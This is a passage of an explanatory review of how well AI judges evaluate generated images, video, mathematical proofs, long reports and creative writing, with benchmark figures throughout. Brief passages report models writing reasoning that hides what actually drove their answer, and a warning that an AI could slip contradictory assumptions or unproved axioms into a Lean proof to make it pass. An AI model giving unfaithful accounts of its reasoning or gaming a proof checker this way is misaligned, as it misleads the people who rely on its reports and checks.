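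Another way to improve a judge is to have it write down its criteria. RubricRM, the judge that Kan and colleagues trained, writes a new rubric for each request. The rubric lists what to assess, gives each item a weight and describes what each score from 0 to 4 means. RubricRM then scores both pictures on each item, and each picture's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

For the party card, the rubric might weight the lettering at 0.5, the train theme at 0.3 and a plausible locomotive at 0.2. If card A scores 4, 3 and 1 on these, its total is 3.1. If card B scores 2, 4 and 4, its total is 3.0, so A wins. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, B would win by 3.4 to 2.5. The rubric shows the judge's priorities, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

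To create training examples, the researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of pictures with the human verdict on each, and had it write a rubric and scores that led to that verdict. They used about 32,000 pairs of generated pictures and 31,000 pairs of edited ones. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, training raised the 9-billion-parameter version's score from 66.9% to 72.0% for text-to-image and from 64.4% to 75.4% for editing. The editing score is slightly above the 74.9% listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both scores listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical to those Hu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so they may belong to the older model.

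The before-and-after comparison can't show how much the rubrics contributed, because the model was also trained on tens of thousands of human preferences. A rough comparison is possible with EditReward, a reward model that was trained on editing pairs from the same source but gives only a single score. Hu and colleagues found that EditReward scored 9.4 points above its base model on single-image edits. RubricRM gained 11.0 points on editing. It used far fewer pairs but started from a newer base model, so the extra benefit of the rubrics could be substantial or close to nothing.

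*Omni-Reward* has a more direct test. Jin and colleagues trained one judge on general preferences alone and another on those preferences plus pairs with written criteria. With ties included, the second judge was more accurate on written answers (75.3% against 54.9%) and edited pictures (59.0% against 53.7%), but not on pictures generated from text (58.4% against 59.1%). Part of the gain on written answers may come from having more training examples.

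Written criteria therefore seem to help most where the judge can already tell whether an output meets them. A judge whose rubric says to count the locomotive's wheels may still miscount them.

### Is the problem seeing or judging?

A judge may approve a faulty picture because it failed to detect the fault, which better vision would fix, or because it detected the fault but gave it too little weight, which calls for better criteria or training.

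*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) tested models from 2024 as judges of one attribute at a time. For anatomy, the models had to classify 50,000 computer-generated human bodies as possible or impossible, half of which had joints bent in impossible ways. For composition, they had to check whether two objects stood in the requested positions, and for style, whether a picture matched a named style.

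| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Best model trained for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The general models did no better than guessing on anatomy. They tended to call energetic but normal poses, such as running or kicking a football, impossible. Even a model trained on such bodies reached only 57.6%. The person scored 78.2%, so the task was not trivial for people either.

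Parthasarathy and colleagues then asked the models to write down the joint angles before giving a verdict. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. This points to a failure of judgement, since the models had some of the information they needed but did not use it properly. But "reasonable" is a loose standard, and a small error in an angle could hide a knee that bends too far. A stricter test would use a simple program to check the angles against the limits of each joint. If the program gave the right verdicts, the models' vision would be good enough.

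The same researchers had more than 40 AI researchers compare pictures on six attributes and overall. The overall verdicts tracked every attribute except whether the requested objects were present, perhaps because most of the pictures included them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall verdicts did track the presence of the objects, the attribute that models judged most accurately. A judge that relies on what it can easily check will put too much weight on faithfulness, even if it can detect the other attributes.

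Evidence on current models suggests that errors come more from vision. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with pictures, and gave them to 18 models in the autumn of 2026. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

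Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the models tested, assigned the causes. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work and got 72%, so the figure doesn't depend on one judge. A test with fewer pictures, though, would produce a smaller share of visual errors.

Extra reasoning helped only slightly on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four variants and measured how often a model got every variant right on four tries each. When they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this figure fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on vision. Hu and colleagues found that taking the majority of nine verdicts from the same image judge raised its accuracy by about one point at most. A judge that misreads a picture will often repeat the mistake when it thinks longer or votes again.

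How often current models misread pictures depends heavily on how researchers choose the questions. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that models could reliably solve. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested on this benchmark, solved only 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions. By comparison, it answered 96.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try.

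Both benchmarks test how well models answer questions about pictures, not how well they judge generated ones. Judging is harder in one way, because nobody tells the judge where to look. A model that can count wheels when asked may not count them when comparing two party cards. Many errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were off by one or had a single wrong element, and a judge that makes such errors could approve a locomotive with an extra wheel.

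Researchers could test whether a judge misses details in pictures or weighs them wrongly by giving it an accurate written description of both pictures alongside the pictures themselves. Missed details would explain its errors if its verdicts then matched people's, and wrong weighting would explain them if they persisted. The bias towards solutions with pictures seems to be at least partly a weighting problem. The drop on pairs from the same generator could come from either problem, since small differences are harder to see and to weigh.

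### What video adds

A judge of video also has to check that things stay consistent over time. Each frame of a cartoon train may look perfect while the train enters a tunnel with three carriages and leaves with four. A judge that scored each frame separately would miss this. A judge that looked at too few frames would also miss it, and could miss a brief fault, such as a flickering face, that occurred between those frames. Kan and colleagues note that their rubrics for still pictures would need new criteria and a new scoring method to cover such changes.

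So far, judges have not done consistently worse on video than on images. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored slightly higher on video in *Omni-Reward*, possibly because video generators at the time made more obvious mistakes. In *GenArena*, comparing two videos instead of scoring each separately raised Qwen3-VL 8B from 62.0% to 73.3% on one test set but only from 57.0% to 61.5% on another. As generators improve, more of the remaining faults are likely to be small or brief, and judges will find those harder to catch.

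## Long reasoning and long reports

Long texts, like videos, can have faults that no single part reveals. A step on page nine of a proof may depend on a claim that wasn't established on page two, and two passages 20 pages apart in a report may contradict each other. One bad step in a proof can invalidate everything that depends on it, while a report is usually still useful despite a bad sentence. But the judge of a report also has to decide whether the whole document covers what the reader needed.

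### Right answers, valid steps and faithful reasoning

Suppose a parent asks a model how many packs of juice to buy for 14 children who will drink two cartons each, with six cartons in a pack. The children need 14 × 2 = 28 cartons, and 28 / 6 is about 4.7, so the parent should buy five packs. If the model writes 14 × 2 = 26 instead, it gets about 4.3 and still rounds up to five, reaching the right answer despite a wrong step.

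Reasoning can also be unfaithful even when its steps are valid, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose the parent had mentioned that five packs were enough last year. The model might settle on five because of that remark and then write out the correct arithmetic. The parent would wrongly conclude that the model worked out the number from this year's guest list.

A judge can't detect this by reading, because the written steps are all sound. Researchers test for it by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. This omission matters when people read the reasoning to predict what a model will do in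 other cases, but it hardly matters for a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

### Outcome and process judging

Outcome judging looks only at the final result, while process judging checks the steps that led to it. Outcome judging can be almost perfect when a reference answer exists. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on questions from recent mathematics papers. An LLM judge compares each final answer with the answer in the source paper, and it was correct for 99.65% of responses. But an outcome judge would give full marks to the calculation with 26 cartons, and many proofs have no final answer to compare.

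OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* drew wide attention to process judging in 2023. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in models' solutions to math problems, then trained a reward model on the labels. When this model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer about 78% of the time, compared with about 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

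Labels for individual steps are expensive, so later teams often produced them automatically. They had a model finish the solution many times from each step and counted how often it reached the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that this score measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. The step with 26 cartons would score well because it reliably leads to five packs.

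### Why length hurts

A strict process judge accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share f of sound steps, and that these mistakes are independent. It then rejects a completely sound solution of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and the proof has 100 steps, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 10-step proof rejected | 100-step proof rejected | 500-step proof rejected |
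|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A developer can reduce these false alarms by making the judge more lenient. But a more lenient judge misses more real errors, and a single missed error can let an invalid proof pass.

### Hard2Verify

To test how well models judge individual steps in difficult mathematics, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step counted as correct only if the solution properly justified it, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were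 entirely correct.

The researchers then tested 29 judges. The table gives balanced accuracy, which for steps is the average of the share of sound steps the judge accepts and the share of faulty steps it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. In the last column, the judge had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none.

| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
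|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 66.8% | 41.8% |

The last model in the table is a reward model trained specifically to score mathematical steps. For finding the first error, it scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Both scores use a measure that penalises lopsided judges.

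Weak judges approved almost every step. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the sound steps but caught only about 14% of the faulty ones. These figures follow from the ordinary average and harmonic mean of the two shares, both of which Pandit and colleagues report. In one typical failure, a solution showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the error.

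The results also show that a judge's mistakes are not independent. GPT-5's figures imply that it accepted at most 94% of sound steps. Solutions averaged about nine steps, so if its mistakes had been independent, it would have accepted fewer than 60% of the sound solutions. But it accepted at least 86%, so its false alarms must have been concentrated in certain solutions, probably including many that also contained real errors. The formula overstates the damage when mistakes cluster like this, but a judge still has more chances to go wrong on a longer proof.

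How researchers ask for the first error also affects how accurately a judge finds it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong, its balanced accuracy rose from 52.5% to 66.1%. GPT-5's rose from 70.6% to 76.7%. Weaker judges gained less consistently, and several got worse on the measure that penalises lopsided judging.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models check their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is fairly easy to do, because a model that called all of its own steps correct would already get the same share right in both tasks. To do better at judging, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 also had the most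 trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may have been harder to spot.

### Marking whole proofs

Judges do fairly well when they have a reference proof and only need to pass or fail each attempt. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this on 200 proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7, counting 6 or more as a pass. The small open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' decision 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. These differences are within the margin of error, even though Opus cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B. All three scores are less impressive given that a judge that failed every proof would match the experts 71.5% of the time.

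Grayzel also tried a stricter rule on a full set of 1,000 proofs, passing a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it. The experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. That error rate may be acceptable for ranking models, but is far too high for deciding whether a theorem is true.

Without a reference proof, the judge has to work out more of the mathematics itself, and stronger models have an advantage. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that judges that check each step in turn may miss the overall structure that resolves an apparent gap. False alarms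 that build up over many steps would also lead a judge to reject correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues also describe two ways in which judges accept bad proofs. A judge may repeat the faulty argument and agree with it, or it may supply a missing argument itself and credit the proof with it. One of the researchers' prompts uses the second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. The researchers raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2% by combining 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable.

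University mathematics seems to be harder to mark. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs by five models, and passed 67.7% of them. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. It passed 74.1% of all the proofs, so the experts had failed about one in six of those it passed.

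The overall pass rate is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's was 72.2%, closer to the experts' rate than GPT-5.2 Pro's was. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the bad proofs, slightly more than GPT-5.2 Pro did, and also failed 12.3% of the good ones, so its two kinds of error partly cancelled out in the overall rate. Judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, but several were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts let authors skip routine steps.

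Gonzalez and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its marks and the experts' fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers conclude that the model largely ignored the new rule. But the experts had marked under the original rubric, so a judge that followed the new one perfectly might also have agreed with them less. Marking the proofs by hand under both rubrics would be a better test.

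Partial marks are a further difficulty, and two studies of the USA Mathematical Olympiad seem to disagree about them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 problems, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two human experts reached 0.76. Judges given a reference solution and a marking scheme scored below 0.70, and the best judge without them reached only 0.53.

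Dekoninck and colleagues had three LLM judges mark models' proofs for the 2026 problems, then had people review every mark. The table shows the total scores as percentages.

| Proofs written by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
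| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4 almost exactly matched the reviewed scores, while the other two judges scored the weaker proofs too high. These results differ from those of Ospanov and colleagues partly because the studies measured agreement differently, and errors on individual proofs can cancel out in a total. The human reviewers also read the judges' explanations. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every fault, so the reviewed scores are not fully independent of the judges. A planted error in an otherwise correct solution may also be harder to find than the mistakes a model makes when it is stuck.

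Dekoninck and colleagues had a model write the marking schemes, then had to revise most of them heavily. They found that minor wording problems in the schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of their disagreement with people.

In BrokenArXiv, one of their tests, a model has to try to prove a statement that a recent paper has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge doesn't need to mark it and only has to recognise whether the model claimed to have one. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 of them and said that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91.

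### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is as reliable at step 100,000 of a proof as at step 1. Someone writes the statement and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The best-known proof checker is Lean. Leonardo de Moura first developed it in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

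In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning its speed grows without limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and verify it. Anyone can now run the check without trusting OpenAI or understanding the mathematics.

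The check establishes that one exact statement follows from Lean's axioms. The official version of the problem lists four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them resolves it. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The case with no outside force needs its own proof. Lean would accept a valid proof of either case, so a reader has to read the statement to know which one was proved.

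The formal statement may also fail to express what its author meant. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) notes that formal verification doesn't answer the question "did I write down the right thing?" Suppose someone wants to prove that a seating plan keeps quarrelling children apart. If the formal version mistakenly assumes that the table has more than eight seats and fewer than six, Lean will accept a proof that the plan works, because anything follows from a contradiction.

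In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that an AI could exploit contradictory assumptions of this kind to make a proof look convincing, though such cases had been rare. Rute also advised caution about axioms that an author adds, since Lean accepts them without proof. A program called Comparator can confirm that a model hasn't changed the meaning of the statement it had to prove, but not that the statement was the right one to prove.

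Having two people formalise the same claim separately can catch such mistakes. This happened with a conjecture in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, for which an AI had produced a Lean proof that was very hard for people to read. A commenter had already formalised the conjecture independently and without AI, and a small amount of extra code turned the AI's proof into a proof of that version too. Both people could still have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but an accidental slip in one version would probably have shown up.

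Lean also can't check a proof until someone has written it in Lean. In the September 2026 edition of MathArena's Lean test, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of the statements. Someone experienced in Lean had checked that each statement matched its source and kept only those whose proofs seemed practical to formalise. Dekoninck and colleagues report that without this selection, models score close to zero. For now, someone has to judge many proofs written in ordinary language.

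### What a judge of reports has to check

Suppose the school asks a model for a report on whether to hire a miniature railway for its summer fair. A good report would cover cost, safety and insurance, and a judge has to notice if one of them is missing. This is hard because the judge has to think of the missing topic without seeing it in the report, and models are worse at listing acceptable answers than at recognising them.

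The judge also has to check that the report's sections agree. One section may describe a train with 12 seats while another bases the budget on 20 passengers per ride, and each looks fine on its own. A report with 200 factual claims contains 19,900 pairs of claims, and the judge has to find the ones that conflict, even though very few could.

Finally, the judge has to check the sources. If the report cites a safety guide for its age limit, the judge can tell whether the limit is right only by reading the guide. A judge that sees only the report can confirm only that it has a citation.

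### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench (June 2026) to test judges on long documents. Its 1,944 instances have outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, some 20 times the average in JudgeBench. The documents include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, long solutions with a final answer to check, and pairs of creative texts. Experts supplied the reference labels. The newest set contains 640 formatted reports in Chinese and English, which the experts marked for structure, presentation and bias without systematically checking the facts. A judge could therefore match these labels well and still be poor at checking sources.

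The researchers tested each judge with only a rubric, with only a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), with both, and with neither. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| What the judge assessed | Alone | With rubric | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a final answer is correct | 59.8% | 55.7% | 89.2% | 81.3% |
| Research reports, plain text | 59.3% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 71.0% |
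| Research reports, formatted | 44.3% | 57.1% | 40.7% | 55.5% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 70.7% | 63.4% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 78.5% | 60.6% | 74.0% | 63.4% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 46.1% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 43.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped a lot when it had to check a final answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.89, and that of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.40 to 0.80. Checking final answers accounted for about three-quarters of the average gain from references across all eight judge configurations and the six kinds of assessment in the table. An expert's report is a looser guide because there are many good ways to write about a subject.

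Rubrics helped with research reports and often hurt elsewhere. They raised the eight judges' average accuracy on the plain-text reports from 55% to 71%. Experts had scored those reports on four named qualities, such as comprehensiveness and readability, so a judge could learn from a rubric what the experts were looking for. When DeepSeek judged the content of surveys, a rubric lowered its accuracy by 18 points. Giving a judge both a rubric and a reference often produced worse results than giving it the reference alone.

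### How ties affect the accuracy figures

Several of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, which may be due to how ties are counted. LongJudgeBench converts the scores for reports into comparisons between pairs, and counts a judge's tie as correct only if the experts also tied. Experts' scores are averages over several people and criteria, so exact ties are probably uncommon. A judge that gives two reports the same round number will usually be marked wrong, even if the experts saw almost no difference between them.

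Suppose the experts have a preference in each of ten pairs. If a judge declares four ties and gets four of the other six pairs right, its accuracy is 40%, even though it was right in two-thirds of the pairs where it chose a winner. Ties probably explain why DeepSeek, judging alone, scored only 44.3% on formatted reports while its ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.24, which is weak agreement but better than chance. Chen and colleagues compare the overall average of 56% with a random baseline of 50%, but that baseline is wrong for a measure that allows ties.

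Ties don't explain every bad result. When GPT-5.2 was given a reference and ranked the content of scientific surveys, its ranking had a correlation of −0.33 with the experts' ranking, which means it tended to reverse the experts' order.

### Why more reading capacity is not enough

Some failures occurred because a few judges could not fit a long report, a reference and a rubric into their input. Chen and colleagues counted these cases as errors, which a model that can read more text at once would avoid. Accuracy fell with length on formatted reports, surveys and final answers, but not consistently on plain-text reports, where the judges did best on the second-shortest quarter.

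In one of the clearest failures, the judge overrated a report that fit within its context window. A user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on electric fields and software commands, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max, the judge, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the experts gave it 5.87. The judge needed to recognise that the orientation was the difficult part of the question, which the general material made easier to overlook.

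In another case, the user asked about Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data that Anthropic had recently released. The report described a different Anthropic feature that also streams data. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the experts gave it 5.37. The judge lacked information that wasn't in the report, so rereading the report would not have corrected the mistake.

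More time to reason helps judges in some cases. On Hard2Verify, raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, on the measure that penalises lopsided judges. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick readings brought no meaningful gain. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge has to work through a proof in order, so several rushed readings can't replace a careful one. On the long documents in LongJudgeBench, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered its average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it helped on the formatted reports.

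A larger input limit would let a judge read an entire proof, but the judge could still accept a faulty step or fill in a missing one itself. It could also compare the seats in section two of a report with the budget in section six, but it couldn't confirm the age limit for the railway without opening the safety guide.

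## Creative writing: judging without an agreed right answer

You can't look up which of two stories is better the way you can check a report's age limit against the safety guide. Competent readers often disagree, and may still disagree after reading carefully and hearing each other's reasons. When a judge model's verdict differs from a reader's, the model may have misread the stories, or the reader may have different taste.

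### Error and taste

Suppose the parent is choosing between two short stories to read aloud at the train party. In story A, a runaway engine ploughs through a cake shop. In story B, an old engine makes its last journey home at dusk. Ana and Ben choose A and Chloe chooses B, so the majority label is A.

Chloe may have made a mistake, perhaps by skipping the last page, or she may like quiet stories. To distinguish these explanations, the table shows how often each reader would choose A if they could read the pair afresh ten times.

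| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three prefer A but misjudge the pair a third of the time | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 of 30 |
| Ana and Ben prefer A, Chloe prefers B, and nobody makes mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 of 30 |

The total and the majority label are the same in both cases. If the readers are making mistakes, asking more of them helps, because the majority of 25 such readers would choose A about 96% of the time. If they differ in taste, asking more of them only measures how common Chloe's taste is. A judge that picks A then matches the majority label but is wrong for Chloe every time. The formula for the agreement ceiling does not distinguish these cases, because it treats all disagreement as error.

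Readers remember stories, so researchers can't run this experiment exactly, but they can check whether a reader's choices follow a pattern across many pairs. If Chloe picks the quieter story in 18 pairs out of 20, carelessness probably doesn't explain her choices. Repetition is easier with an LLM judge. Motwani and colleagues repeated their story comparisons seven times, and note that this averages out random variation in the judge's answers but can't remove disagreement caused by real ambiguity.

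### What readers disagree about

Two readers may choose different stories because they noticed different qualities or because they value those qualities differently. To separate these causes, Cao and colleagues asked judges which answer was better overall and also how the answers compared on single qualities, such as which was more detailed. On the 21 disputed pairs, seven people agreed on the winner only 58% of the time but agreed on the single qualities 93% of the time. LLM judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the qualities.

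The 86% is somewhat inflated, because it counts only verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the answers. Agreement was also much lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64%). The pairs came from general collections of answers, so the pattern may be weaker for fiction, where readers can disagree about whether a character is convincing.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five collections of fiction, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone, and trained a small model to predict each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and to variety in rhythm and rhetoric.

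The collections also differed greatly in how often readers favoured the AI's text.

| Readers | Human authors | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| Critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the readers' priorities, but the critics were also comparing the AI with much better authors. The critics and business students read different stories, which could explain part of the difference in their judgments. Having both groups read the same stories would separate the effect of the readers' priorities from that of the stories.

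If disagreement among readers carries information, a test for judges should preserve it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human verdicts on each item in a set of open-ended requests and answers. They found that LLM judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Some of this gap is expected, because answers of similar quality give a judge little variation to track. Researchers can test a judge more fairly by scoring it on whether it predicts how the 25 verdicts split, such as 15 for answer A and 10 for answer B.

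### Why originality can't be read off one text

Suppose the model writes a party story about a small engine that doubts it can climb a hill and keeps encouraging itself until it reaches the top. A judge unfamiliar with *The Little Engine That Could* might call the story highly original. Nothing in the text would reveal the mistake, because a story's originality depends on what was written before it.

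A judge also needs to know what else the model writes. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. A judge who saw only one answer couldn't tell that the comparison was so common.

This kind of sameness is hard to measure. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters in models' metaphors about time, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted their own set of model answers by content, they found one dominant idea and 36 less common ones, with weavers in only 13.6% of answers. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

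They also found that similarity scores can overstate how much answers converge. Jiang and colleagues had treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Nobody had given people the same requests for metaphors, so it's unclear how much more repetitive the models are than human writers.

Comparing a story with existing text doesn't solve the problem either. The Creativity Index measures how far a text can be pieced together from passages on the web. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and readers' ratings of creativity across 200 short stories, so the index barely predicted the ratings. Such a measure gives good scores to familiar plots in new wording and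 to nonsense. Readers' ratings are an imperfect standard of originality, though, since people can compare a story only with what they have read.

### How people judge creativity

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile addressed this problem by proposing the consensual assessment technique, in which experts in a field rate a set of works independently and without a list of criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) explains that the technique relies on defining a work as creative to the extent that the experts independently agree that it is. The experts have to work separately because otherwise their agreement might only show that the most confident person persuaded the rest.

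A 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found that experts working under these conditions agreed extremely closely about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. But teenagers' work probably varies a great deal in skill, which makes agreement easier than it would be for the work of published authors. The definition also provides no answer when experts disagree, and it doesn't distinguish good judgment from a fashion that all the experts share.

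Editors' decisions are a weaker guide, because they depend on more than the writing. In a 1975 experiment, Chuck Ross retyped *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's National Book Award-winning novel, and submitted it under a pseudonym. The publisher Houghton Mifflin praised the style but turned the book down, so the rejection isn't evidence that its editors misjudged the prose.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) presents the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, such as whether it works on more than one level of meaning. The test is adapted from Torrance's tests of creative thinking, which measure how many ideas a person has (fluency), how varied they are (flexibility), how unusual they are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration). Eight experts in creative writing helped turn these four measures into questions about stories.

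The researchers then took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten other experts, three per story, answered the questions without knowing who had written what. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models write.

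The experts' agreement on individual questions averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (a measure related to Cohen's kappa, for more than two raters). Agreement was highest, at 0.66, on original themes and on levels of meaning. It was lowest, at 0.27, on two questions that sound more straightforward, including whether the story was coherent. For the total number of tests each story passed, the correlation between experts was 0.69. Experts can therefore agree fairly well about how good a story is while disagreeing about which of its parts succeed.

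The three LLM judges that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried had near-zero correlations with the experts. *CreativityPrism* (2025) later found that an LLM judge could stand in for a human annotator on some of the questions when given one passing and one failing example. It used only questions on which the experts agreed with a kappa of at least 0.4, which excluded eight of the 14.

LLM judges have done better on simpler creative tasks. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes a study where the task was to think of unusual uses for an object. An LLM judge's rank correlation with human raters was 0.49, compared with 0.39 between the raters. On a more complex task with several steps, another judge's correlation was only 0.31, although this was a different kind of correlation.

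### What happens when the obvious faults are gone

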